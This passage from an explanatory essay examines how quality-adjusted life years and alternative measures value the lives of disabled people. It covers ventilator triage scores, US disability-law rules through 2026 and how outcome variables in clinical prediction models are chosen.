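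Harris replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995). According to the Pomona notes, he argued that everyone has an equal interest in staying alive, and that people behind a veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery. He also argued that a lottery makes everyone eligible to survive, whereas QALYs make only half the people eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered in *Another peep behind the veil* that a guaranteed place in the lottery is no advantage if you still have only a 50% chance of living.

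John and colleagues have a better objection, which is that the choice is between whole lives. Let both people be 40 now, with 40 more years if treated, and let one of them have had a disability with a weight of 0.55 since birth. In lifetime QALYs, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Disabled person's life | Other person's life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the disabled person | 80 × 0.55 = 44 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 42 |
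| Save the other person | 40 × 0.55 = 22 | 80 × 1 = 80 | 51 |

Saving the person without the disability gives the higher average, but it also produces the worst life in the table, a short life with a disability. Rawls thought people behind the veil would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible, and on that view they would save the person with the disability.

This objection applies only if the person was disabled before their life was in danger. In Harris's example, the accident that threatens a man's life also causes his paraplegia. He would have had 40 years in full health before it, so whichever person dies will have had 40 QALYs, and the worst outcome is the same under both rules. The objection is therefore strongest for people with lifelong disabilities.

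### Is 0.6 the right weight?

So far both sides have assumed that the disability makes life worse by the amount the weight implies. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Just over half (54.3%) of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their lives undesirable. The interviews were meant to find out how people arrive at such answers, so the percentage is a poor estimate for disabled people in general.

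The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) relies on a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, who found that in most studies disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower for certain disabilities. Discrimination does not seem to explain the whole difference. Advocates sometimes cite this research as showing that the ratings are about equal, which overstates the evidence. Hiller also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives, and their ratings are much higher than non-disabled people expect. Many weights are therefore probably too low, but the research doesn't support setting them all to 1.

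Philosophers also disagree about how to treat adaptation. After becoming disabled, people learn new skills, take up new goals, compare themselves with different people and get used to discomfort. Dan Brock and others suspect that some of the resulting satisfaction hides a real loss, as when people stop valuing what they can no longer have. Elizabeth Barnes replies that this argument is circular, because we have no reason to treat a disabled person's report of a good life as distorted unless we already know that disability makes life worse. People also adapt to having children or moving abroad, and few philosophers dismiss what they say about those changes.

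Some of the testimony is about what people do more than how they feel. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food. She ran a psychotherapy practice, served on several boards and took her blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with friends. It is hard to explain these activities by lowered expectations. It seems right to count new skills in full, since they change what a person can do. Whether getting used to pain also makes a life better depends on whether well-being consists of how people feel or of what they have and do, and surveys can't settle that question.

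Using disabled people's own ratings would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6 and people who have it give it 0.9. With the higher weight, extending the life of someone with the condition by ten years gains 9 QALYs instead of 6, but curing someone who has ten years left to live gains only 1 instead of 4. If a group persuades a health system to adopt its ratings, the system may then decide that treatments for the group's condition are no longer worth the price.

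Weights also depend on where people live. John and colleagues cite the philosopher John Broome, who pointed out that deafness is less bad for someone with internet access. If wheelchair users have worse lives in a city without ramps, an accurate local weight would make saving their lives count for less because the city hadn't built ramps.

### The QALY trap

The simplest way to treat both people in the ten-year example equally is to drop the weights and count years of life, which gives each of them 10. But then a hip replacement that ends years of pain has no measured benefit, because it doesn't extend life. This is the health economists' main argument for keeping the weights. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, makes this argument in *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY*. ICER also says that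 ignoring quality of life means ignoring what patients have learned from living with illness, and that high prices do particular harm to disabled people, who often need more care.

Suppose a health system keeps the weights but counts every year of a saved life as 1, whatever the person's disability. In 2000 Peter Ubel and colleagues described the result as a trap. If a year with paraplegia already counts as 1, curing the paraplegia cannot add anything. John and colleagues show that the problem goes deeper than the arithmetic:

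1. Saving a disabled person's life is as good as saving a non-disabled person's life.
2. Saving a disabled person and also curing the disability is better than only saving her.
3. It follows that saving and curing the disabled person is better than saving the non-disabled person, although both of them end up alive and in full health.

Most people accept the first two statements but find the third hard to believe. Ubel and colleagues proposed deciding separately about saving a life and curing a disability, so that a cure has value on its own but adds none to a treatment that also saves the patient's life. John and colleagues object that a health system would then pay more for two drugs, one that saves the patient and one that cures her, than for a single drug that does both.

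Frances Kamm, another philosopher, rejects the assumption behind the third statement, that if one option is better than a second and the second is as good as a third, the first must be better than the third. John and colleagues test her view with a hypothetical case in an emergency room. Staff are about to toss a coin to decide whether to treat a healthy patient or a chronically ill one. A third patient then arrives who is just as ill as the second, but whose chronic illness the treatment would also cure. Kamm's view implies that staff should send the second patient away and toss the coin between the other two. It is hard to explain to the second patient why he should lose his chance of treatment because someone else arrived.

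Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that every way of ranking treatments has some result like this. Alice and Beth, both 20 and healthy until now, have a fatal disease, and only one of them can be treated. With treatment, Alice would live for 45 years but go blind. Beth could live for either 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight, and she strongly prefers the 35. Sixty blind years for Beth seem better than 45 for Alice. Beth's 35 sighted years are better than her 60 blind ones, since she prefers them and nobody else is affected. But choosing Beth's 35 years over Alice's 45 means letting Alice die because she would be blind. Anyone who refuses to do that ends up with a circular ranking, in which each option is worse than one of the others.

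If blindness has a weight of 0.5, the three options are worth 22.5, 30 and 35 QALYs, so Beth gets her 35 years. Beckstead and Ord conclude that any ranking must have at least one of four unwelcome results, and that discrimination against disabled people is one of the four. They do not claim this proves QALYs right, only that it is not clear that health systems should give up the health gains QALYs bring in order to avoid this discrimination.

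John and colleagues prefer a moderate form of *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. This would not help Alice, who was as healthy as Beth until they fell ill, but it could help someone who had been blind for years. In the ten-year example, the disabled person's 6 QALYs would equal the other's 10 if each of hers counted 1⅔ times as much. With that weighting, saving and curing her would be worth 16.7, so a prioritarian would accept the third statement, but for the reason that she has had a worse life so far. Disabled people who deny that their lives have been worse will not find that reason appealing.

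### Two alternatives on the same numbers

Health economists have proposed measures that value added years equally but still count quality of life. ICER reports one of them, the equal value life year (evLY), alongside QALYs. ICER's *QALY and EVLY Guide* (2024) explains that it gives every year a treatment adds to a patient's life the same weight. That weight is 0.851, the average for American adults. Improvements in the years a patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs:

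evLYs gained = Σ 0.851(S₁ − S₀) + Σ S₀(Q₁ − Q₀)

Basu, Carlson and Veenstra, in *Health Years in Total*, proposed a measure (HYT) that adds up years of life and improvements in quality separately. It counts improvements in all the years a patient lives with the treatment, including the added ones:

HYTs gained = Σ (S₁ − S₀) + Σ S₁(Q₁ − Q₀)

Both formulas apply when a treatment extends life; otherwise the result is the same as in QALYs. With ten years and a weight of 0.6 for the disability, the measures compare as follows:

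| Treatment | QALYs | Life-years | evLYs | HYTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a person in full health | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Saves a disabled person | 6 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Saves a disabled person and cures the disability | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 14 |
| Cures the disability in someone who would live anyway | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both new measures give equal value to saving either person, and both give credit for a cure when the patient's life is not at risk. They differ in the third row. With evLYs, curing a person as well as saving their life adds nothing. *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)*, from the American patient advocacy group PIPC, criticises the measure for this. With HYTs, the cure adds 4, but saving and curing a disabled person then counts for more than saving someone in full health. Each measure therefore implies one of the conclusions that make up the trap.

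The HYT result of 14 also depends on the odd step of giving a weight of 0.6 to years in which the patient would have been dead without treatment. Paulden, Sampson and colleagues object to this in *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total*. They also show that with HYTs, the preferred choice between two treatments can change when a third becomes available, as in Kamm's emergency room.

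With evLYs, the ranking of two treatments can depend on which one patients already receive. Suppose drug J gives patients ten years at a weight of 0.8, and drug K gives them twelve years at 0.65. If J is the standard treatment, K scores 10 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.851 = 8.2 against J's 8.0, so the health system switches to K. Once K is the standard, J doesn't extend life relative to it, so the analyst uses ordinary QALYs. J then scores 8.0 against K's 7.8, and the health system should switch back. Such reversals are probably rare, because they require a drug that extends life but makes it so much worse that patients lose QALYs overall.

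Paulden and colleagues advise decision-makers to avoid both measures. According to ISPOR's summary of their paper, *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total*, they think a health system that wants to favour some patients should give those patients' QALYs extra weight. A published reply, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, defends HYTs on the ground stated in its title. The reply has some force, because people who find the third statement of the trap unbelievable are being inconsistent too. But a health system has to decide which drugs to fund first, and it can't do that with a measure that reverses its own rankings.

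Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, recommend a different formula, which divides the value of each year by the value of the patient's health before the illness. For a person with a lifelong weight of 0.6, ten more years at 0.6 would then count as ten full years. Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that this prevents discrimination only under certain assumptions.

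In practice, the choice of measure often matters less than in these examples. In 32 comparisons by ICER between 2019 and 2021, evLYs were on average 16% higher than QALYs, and in about a third of them the two were identical because the treatment didn't extend life. The largest differences were for sickle cell disease. Measures that produce higher numbers make treatments look more cost-effective unless the limit on cost per unit is lowered. Basu and colleagues calculate that a limit of $50,000 per QALY corresponds to $34,000 per HYT.

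### Where prediction models use QALYs or life-years

Few, if any, clinical prediction models in routine use appear to predict QALYs. One obstacle is that health records do not contain them. Developers would need years of repeated questionnaires and a set of weights to calculate QALYs for each patient. The British liver score predicts days of life within its five-year limit, but does not weight them for quality of life.

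QALYs more often affect the threshold at which doctors act on a prediction. Under the earlier formula, a drug is worthwhile above a risk of H/(B + H), where the benefit B and the harm H can both be in QALYs. If B is 1.8 and H is 0.2, the threshold is 10%. Suppose the benefit is entirely extra years of life, and an analyst calculates a separate threshold for people with a disability weighted at 0.6. B falls to 1.08 and the threshold rises to 16%. A disabled person with a 12% risk would then miss out on the drug, even though the model predicted her risk correctly and her disability did not count against her in the prediction.

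A single threshold for everyone avoids this. ICER defends QALYs but wants lawmakers to stop states from using them to pick out groups for whom a treatment is less cost-effective because of age, severity of illness or an existing disability. American public insurers cannot use QALYs to decide coverage, but some private insurers draw on ICER's work, as ISPOR's *The QALY Turns 50* reports.

Unweighted life-years have come closer to serving as a model's outcome in selection for lung cancer screening. Most of the models used there predict risk. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* compares nine of them on how well they identify people who will develop lung cancer or die from it within six years. A model of life-years gained also accounts for how long each person would live if screening prevented their death from lung cancer.

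Suppose screening prevents one in five deaths from lung cancer. A hypothetical 79-year-old male smoker has a 6% risk of dying from it and would otherwise live for 5 more years, so his expected gain from screening is 0.06 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.06 years, or 22 days. A 60-year-old female smoker has a 3% risk and would otherwise live for 16 more years, so her expected gain is 35 days. Ranking the two by life-years gained instead of by risk would therefore put the woman first.

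I.M. Matters (2019), a magazine of the American College of Physicians, reported a simulation of both rules among Americans aged 40 to 84 who had ever smoked:

| Selection by | Years of life gained | Lung cancer deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 607,800 | 55,000 |
| Life-years gained | 633,400 | 52,600 |

Selecting by life-years gains 25,600 more years of life but prevents 2,400 fewer deaths, which is about 11 extra years for each additional death. Harris would presumably choose the rule that prevents more deaths, and a health system that maximises life-years would choose the other. Both rules did much better than the American screening criteria of the time.

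The life-years rule has no quality weights, so it counts a year with paraplegia the same as any other year. It can still rank disabled people lower if their condition shortens their lives. The same applies to heavy smokers with other illnesses. *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT* notes that they do not benefit most from screening, partly because heart disease reduces the years they could gain. A shorter life expectancy limits how much screening can help someone, so it is easier to defend than a quality weight, though the person who misses out may not see much difference.

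Most screening programmes have not adopted either kind of model. According to *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, eligibility still depends largely on age and smoking history. Analysts use QALYs to compare whole groups that a programme might admit. In *Incorporating High-Risk Individuals Beyond Smoking History Into Lung Cancer Screening*, a study from Hong Kong, screening people at high risk because of their smoking cost $14,122 per QALY, and screening people at high risk for other reasons cost $9,610. Per unweighted year of life, the figures were $10,486 and $7,272. The second group was better value with or without the quality weights.

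## Which outcome measures has disability law restricted?

In the United States, the law partly determines how much weight a health programme gives to a year of life with a disability. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the President and Congress, helped bring this about with its 2019 report *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability*. The council objected that using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) places less value on extending a disabled person's life, and urged Congress to keep QALYs out of Medicare and Medicaid.

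Congress had already restricted some uses of cost-per-QALY thresholds in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The relevant clause, quoted in a comment to regulators by the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023), stops a federally backed research institute from using such a threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also stops the health secretary from using one to decide what Medicare covers or pays for. The ban extends to any "similar measure that discounts the value of a life" because of disability.

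The clause restricts only thresholds, so a researcher may still report that a drug gains six QALYs, and it doesn't mention Medicaid or private insurers. Some advocates also doubted that banning QALYs by name would achieve much. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) warned that payers could switch to similar methods with the same effect, and wanted a rule against any tool that values added life less because the patient has a disability.

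### Who would get a ventilator?

In March 2020, American hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. Many states already had plans for such an emergency, known as *crisis standards of care*, and others wrote them in a hurry. Officials had to decide which outcome should determine a patient's priority, much as developers of a prediction model have to decide which outcome it should predict.

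Some of the plans used disability directly as a criterion. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disability as poor candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee's plan excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease who needed help with daily life. Pennsylvania's draft scored patients on organ failure and added penalty points for chronic illnesses expected to shorten their lives.

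Disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and within months Alabama withdrew the 2010 plan, Pennsylvania dropped its list of conditions and Tennessee removed its exclusions. In August 2020 Utah agreed that patients should not rank lower because a disability meant they would need more treatment, and that doctors might have to adjust the scoring for disabled patients.

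Advocates accepted short-term survival as a criterion more readily than long-term survival. In a hypothetical example, two patients with Covid-19 each have a 70% chance of leaving hospital alive if they get a ventilator. One has a muscle disease and would then live for about 10 more years, while the other would live for 30. They rank equally on short-term survival, but the second patient ranks higher on expected years of life, by 21 to 7, solely because of the first patient's disability. Short-term survival more closely measures whether the ventilator will work. Doctors can also predict it better, which leaves less room for their assumptions about disabled people's lives.

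The drawback of preferring short-term survival is that a hospital ignoring everything after discharge treats a patient who would gain six weeks the same as one who would gain 30 years. Most people would probably want to count imminent death from another illness, but then someone has to decide how soon is imminent. "Short-term" could mean survival to discharge or for a year.

### Organ-failure scores

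Most plans that predicted short-term survival used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. A higher total means worse organ failure. The points for the brain come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to grade brain injuries by how a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves.

HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a federal rule that addresses triage, explains how coma scores can overstate a disabled patient's risk of dying soon. A patient who can't say intelligible words or move on command gets a worse score, but autism and cerebral palsy can have these effects without making death any more likely in the short term.

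Suppose a man with cerebral palsy makes sounds but not words, and can't move when asked. On an ordinary day at home, he might score 11 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, with 4 points for his eyes, 2 for speech and 5 for movement. SOFA converts that into 2 points for brain dysfunction. If he then catches pneumonia and his lungs and kidneys add 5 points, his SOFA score is 7, while an equally ill patient without cerebral palsy has a score of 5. Under a plan that gave first priority to patients with scores below 6, only the other patient would qualify.

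This is a measurement error rather than a disagreement about values. Everyone involved wants to know who will survive, but the score misestimates this man's chances. HHS therefore says hospitals may have to adjust such tools for disabled patients. In general, it wants estimates of the risk of death to reflect the illness that brought the patient in, not a disability they already had.

SOFA also predicted death poorly in patients without disabilities. In 2021 Raschke and colleagues tested it on 675 patients who needed a ventilator for Covid-19 pneumonia. Its AUC for death was 0.59, not far above chance, while age alone had an AUC of 0.66. SOFA may have performed poorly partly because many of the patients who most needed ranking had similar scores. Ranking patients by age, however, raises its own discrimination problem.

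Another 2021 study, by Ashana and colleagues, found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for White patients. A plan based on SOFA would therefore have given some Black patients a lower priority than their actual chances of survival justified. The gap shrank when the researchers left out creatinine, the blood test SOFA uses for the kidneys. Creatinine can be high because of long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans. As with cerebral palsy, SOFA counts an old condition as a sign of new organ failure.

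### England's frailty scale

England had a similar dispute over a simpler tool, the Clinical Frailty Scale, which has nine grades running from very fit to terminally ill. On 20 March 2020 NICE advised hospitals to assess adults with the scale and to consider whether critical care was appropriate for patients at grade 5 or above. The middle and upper grades depend largely on how much help a person needs, so a healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability who needs help with washing and dressing could count as severely frail.

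Disability groups protested, and NICE revised the advice within days. It told doctors not to use the scale for people under 65, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess those patients individually. The change makes sense because researchers developed the scale with older people. Needing help is often a sign of declining health at that age, but usually not in a young person with a lifelong disability.

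### What the 2024 disability rule prohibits

In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule applies to hospitals and insurers that receive HHS money, and two of its provisions concern outcome measures.

The first, section 84.56, concerns medical treatment. A hospital may not deny or limit a disabled person's treatment because of:

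- bias or stereotypes
- a judgment that the person will be a burden on others
- a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less than other lives, or is not worth living.

It also may not refuse a disabled person treatment for a separate condition if it would treat a similar patient without the disability. Doctors can still decline treatment for a legitimate reason, such as that it would not work, but it can be hard to tell a legitimate reason from discrimination. For example, if a drug for failing eyesight was tested only in patients who still had a minimum level of vision, an insurer might restrict the drug to such patients. HHS declined to say whether that would be allowed and said the answer would depend on the facts.

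Disability law covers transplant decisions from referral to ranking on the waiting list. In a case that HHS settled in 2019, a patient alleged that a medical centre had refused to evaluate them for a heart transplant because they were autistic and might struggle with care after the operation. The centre agreed to reconsider the patient, taking into account the help they could get.

Section 84.57 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Value assessment methods*, 2024) bars organisations that receive HHS money from refusing people care, or giving them a worse chance of getting it, by relying on a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". The rule doesn't name the QALY, so it also covers substitutes that work the same way, as the Alliance for Aging Research had wanted. Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act*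 notes that the rule is broader than the Affordable Care Act's limit but still allows methods of assessing value that don't discriminate.

### Does the rule reach the choice of an outcome variable?

The rule restricts how organisations use a measure, not how researchers build one. A university team can publish a model that predicts QALYs, and a legal problem arises only when a hospital or insurer uses it to decide who gets care. On a plain reading of section 84.57, the outcomes discussed so far would come out roughly like this:

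| Outcome used to decide who gets treatment | Does it discount added life because of disability? |
|---|---|
| QALYs, for a treatment that extends life | Yes |
| QALYs, for a treatment that only relieves symptoms | No, because no life is added |
| Equal value life years | No, because every added year has the same weight |
| Unweighted life-years | Not directly, but people whose disability shortens their lives gain fewer years |
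| Death or severe disability | Apparently yes |
| Cost | No, because it puts no value on life |

The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, an American legal organisation, argued in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that using QALYs is unlawful even when analysts report equal value life years alongside them. By contrast, Families USA (2024), a health consumer group, asked HHS to state explicitly that payers could use equal value life years to negotiate drug prices.

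The fifth row matters most for clinical prediction models. A composite of death and severe disability in effect gives life with a severe disability a weight of 0, a much steeper discount than a QALY weight of 0.6. The law probably covers the patients too, since HHS says that someone regaining consciousness after a brain injury would "almost certainly" count as disabled. If a hospital ranked coma patients by their risk of a "poor outcome" and withdrew intensive care from those at highest risk, the practice would be hard to reconcile with either provision.

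Doctors mostly use these predictions to advise families, who then decide. The rule doesn't require treatment without consent, and it lets doctors explain the likely results of different treatments, as long as they don't discriminate in seeking consent. A family that hears "65% risk of a poor outcome" may still stop treatment without learning that most of that risk was of disability, not death. Section 504 may do little about this, because the family receives the value judgment as medical information.

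### Decision-support tools

A second rule from 2024 applies more directly to prediction models. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Section 92.210 of the rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". These include paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The rule covers tools that determine eligibility for care or assess medical necessity if they affect clinical decisions. It would seem to cover a score that selects patients for extra nursing support.

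Hospitals and insurers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic as an input variable, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. They can meet this duty without examining what a tool predicts. The cost-based score that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input, so a hospital checking only for tools that did could have missed it. Its bias came from the outcome variable.

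The general prohibition in section 92.210 has no such limit, so it could in principle apply to a badly chosen outcome. Its practical reach depends on whether discrimination has to be intentional, which the courts have not settled. In *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV challenged a health plan that made them get their medicines by post, because the requirement harmed them more than other members. The case reached the Supreme Court but was dismissed, which left open whether Sections 504 and 1557 allow claims about unintended effects, according to CHLPI (2025), a health law centre.

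Enforcement is also uncertain. Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the duty to check their tools. The American College of Radiology noted at the time that HHS's intentions were unclear because the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and taken down several online compliance guides.

### The law in December 2026

Courts have invalidated parts of both 2024 rules. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the sections of the Section 1557 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The rule's other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), so the provision on decision-support tools still applies.

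The challenge to the Section 504 rule looked more dangerous, because Texas and the other states that sued asked the court to strike down the whole rule. They objected mainly to *community integration*, the requirement to serve disabled people in ordinary settings rather than institutions where possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the law did not impose this requirement on states in their treatment of people with mental disabilities, and the government stopped defending it.

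The two sides then listed the provisions they agreed to remove in State of Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). The list covers the definition of "most integrated setting", the main section on integration and four related passages, but not section 84.56 or 84.57. The court granted the motion on 23 September 2026, and LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) reports that the court removed those provisions. Disability groups condemned the order in DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), but confirmed that it leaves the rest of the rule unchanged.

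The ban on discounting added life therefore still stands, and nothing since September appears to have changed it. But it is less secure than it was in 2024. The agreement dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so the states can bring those claims again, and the government has shown that it won't always defend its own rule.

Protection against unintended racial bias has weakened more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's regulations had applied the ban to *disparate impact*, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced a final rule that removed this protection, effective immediately. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its own regulations the previous December.

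Patients have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, so they depended on the government to act for them. Now that HHS has eliminated its disparate impact provisions, they are "effectively without recourse" under Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

A biased proxy is a typical case of disparate impact because it can do harm that nobody intended. Title VI would now apply to the cost-based score only if investigators could show intent. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it looks for intent. An audit showing that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score could therefore help start an investigation, especially if the hospital saw the audit and did nothing, though a hospital can know about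 a disparity without intending it.

The repeal applies only to Title VI. Section 504 still covers disability, and some state laws may go further than federal law on race, as the New York regulators' response to the cost-based score suggests. The effect on Section 1557 is harder to predict, because it takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI and courts may read the two the same way.

### Does banning a measure hide the trade-off?

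Economists and some patients worry that banning a measure makes rationing less visible without ending it. An insurer with a fixed budget must still refuse to pay for some treatments, even if it is barred from using QALYs. It can do so through high charges, paperwork or private negotiations, where nobody can see how it valued one patient's life against another's. People who can't afford the charges then go without treatment, and many of them are disabled.

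In a comment from Patients For Affordable Drugs (2023), a man with incurable blood cancer writes that the three main drugs keeping him alive have a list price of more than $960,000 a year. He says he doesn't know if that is fair, because the United States has no process for working out what a drug is worth and telling patients. He also acknowledges the disability community's serious concern about QALYs.

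Advocates reply that a useful purpose doesn't excuse a discriminatory tool. The Alliance for Aging Research welcomed the 2024 rule on that ground and hoped it would lead to better methods. The National Council on Disability has described several, including the equal value life year and health years in total, so insurers can still compare treatments openly. These measures can give self-contradictory results, as with drugs J and K, but that is a reason to choose carefully between them, not to go back to discounting disabled people's lives.

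This seems a good answer to the claim that a ban makes open comparison impossible. It is a weaker answer to the worry about what hospitals and insurers will do, because the law doesn't require them to adopt a better measure or publish the one they use. The triage complaints succeeded quickly in part because states had put their criteria in writing. Anyone could read that Alabama considered people with severe intellectual disability poor candidates for a ventilator. A doctor who refuses someone a ventilator for the same reason, without writing it down, breaks the same rule, but the patient would have great difficulty proving it.

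## Who should choose the outcome, and how?

Disability law rules out some outcomes but doesn't specify which one a hospital should use instead. Reformers have tried four ways to improve the choice. Developers can predict something closer to what patients feel, or predict several outcomes and let people weight them openly. Officials can consult the public, and journals or regulators can require developers to justify their choice. Nobody seems to have tested these approaches head to head, so any comparison has to rely on what each has achieved in separate cases.

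### Patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 by looking at an X-ray. The scale comes from 1950s studies of white British people. Black Americans report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and most researchers have looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress or isolation.

In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested whether the grades were missing something inside the knee. They trained a neural network to predict, from an X-ray of a knee, the pain score that the patient had given for that knee. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical discussion of the study, describes it as new because the researchers built the model to reduce a health disparity, whereas others had used models to detect one.

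The data came from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The researchers built the model on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295. On the pain score, 0 is the worst and 100 means no pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than the rest, and the question was how much of that gap an X-ray could explain:

| Comparison | Gap in pain score | Share of gap explained |
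|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Patients with the same predicted pain | 6.1 | 43% |

The predictions also explained more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%). The network's only input was the X-ray, so whatever it learned must be visible there. It could have inferred a patient's race from the image and used that to predict pain, but it also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race.

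When the researchers left every Black patient out of the training data, the network's predictions explained only about half as much of the racial gap. They also simulated a rule under which patients would be considered for knee replacement if both their pain and their arthritis were severe. Judging the severity of arthritis by predicted pain instead of the radiologist's grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

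Self-reported pain also has weaknesses as a label. Two people with the same discomfort may choose different numbers, and the number also depends on stress and on what a person has to do all day. Predicting pain from the X-ray removes some of these differences, because an X-ray doesn't show a patient's stress. But the predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades. That is enough to compare groups, but not to tell much about one person's knee. The researchers also could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

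Pain is also not the same as benefit from surgery. No trial has shown that surgery does more for patients whose X-rays look worse on either measure, so the doubling shows who might get an operation, not who should. X-rays paired with patients' own reports of pain are also much harder to obtain than X-rays with a radiologist's reading, according to slides on the study from the National Academies.

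### Several outcomes, weighted openly

Choosing an outcome is unusually simple for knee pain, because most patients want less of it. Someone deciding whether to take a blood thinner has to weigh a lower risk of stroke against a higher risk of bleeding, and so needs predictions of both.

Martin, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes*, ask developers to state the *risk estimand*, the exact kind of risk a model is meant to estimate. They distinguish four:

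| Risk estimand | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | Lung cancer now | Only this outcome affects the decision, and no other event can prevent it |
| Competing outcomes | Heart disease within ten years, or death from another cause first | One event can prevent the other |
| A composite | Ventilation, intensive care or death from Covid-19 | The decision is the same whichever event happens |
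| Combinations of outcomes | Stroke, major bleeding, both or neither | The decision depends on which events happen together |

Martin and colleagues advise caution with composite outcomes and set a strict condition for using them. "Death or severe disability" after cardiac arrest would not meet that condition if a family would decide differently for a patient likely to die than for one likely to live with a severe disability.

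The model supplies the probabilities and the patient supplies utilities. If pₖ is the probability of combination k under a given option, and Uₖ is how good that combination would be, then

expected utility = Σ pₖUₖ,

and the patient should take the option with the higher total. (Martin and colleagues use the risks without treatment and put the drug's effect into the utilities. Separate risks for each option are easier to follow.)

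Take an invented patient whose risk of stroke would fall from 6% to 2% on the drug, while the risk of a major bleed would rise from 1% to 4%. Suppose nobody has both. Let a stroke count as 1 unit of harm and a bleed as w units. The expected harm is 0.06 + 0.01w without the drug and 0.02 + 0.04w with it, so the drug is worthwhile when

0.04 > 0.03w, or w < 1⅓.

| Weight of a bleed | Expected harm without the drug | Expected harm with it | Take the drug? |
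|---|---|---|---|
| Half a stroke | 0.065 | 0.040 | Yes |
| One and a half strokes | 0.075 | 0.080 | No |

A composite model of "stroke or major bleed" would show the risk falling from 7% to 6% and favour the drug for everybody, because it implicitly sets w to 1.

Suppose a second patient has the same risk of stroke but has bled before, so the drug would raise the risk of a bleed from 3% to 12%. For this patient, the drug is worthwhile only if w is below 0.44. A stroke model gives both patients the same prediction, so doctors who use one have to treat the danger of bleeding as if it were the same for everyone.

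In practice, some people have both events, and developers can't calculate the risk of both by multiplying the separate risks, because one event may change the chance of the other. They need a model of the combinations and good data on every outcome. They also need to know how the drug affects each risk, which ordinary records may not show. Utilities are also hard to obtain. A patient who has never had a stroke can only guess how bad one would be, and might answer differently if asked again a week later.

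Still, this approach, which resembles Jeffrey's proposal, does the most to keep developers' values out of a patient's decision.

Letting the patient set w works because the same patient might have the stroke or the bleed. It wouldn't work for allocating donated lungs, because each patient on the waiting list would choose the weights that put them first. The list therefore needs one set of weights for everybody.

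### A life-years score for kidneys

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. *Voices in the Code* (Robinson, 2022) describes how the OPTN spent about ten years rewriting the kidney rule, which until then had depended mainly on waiting time.

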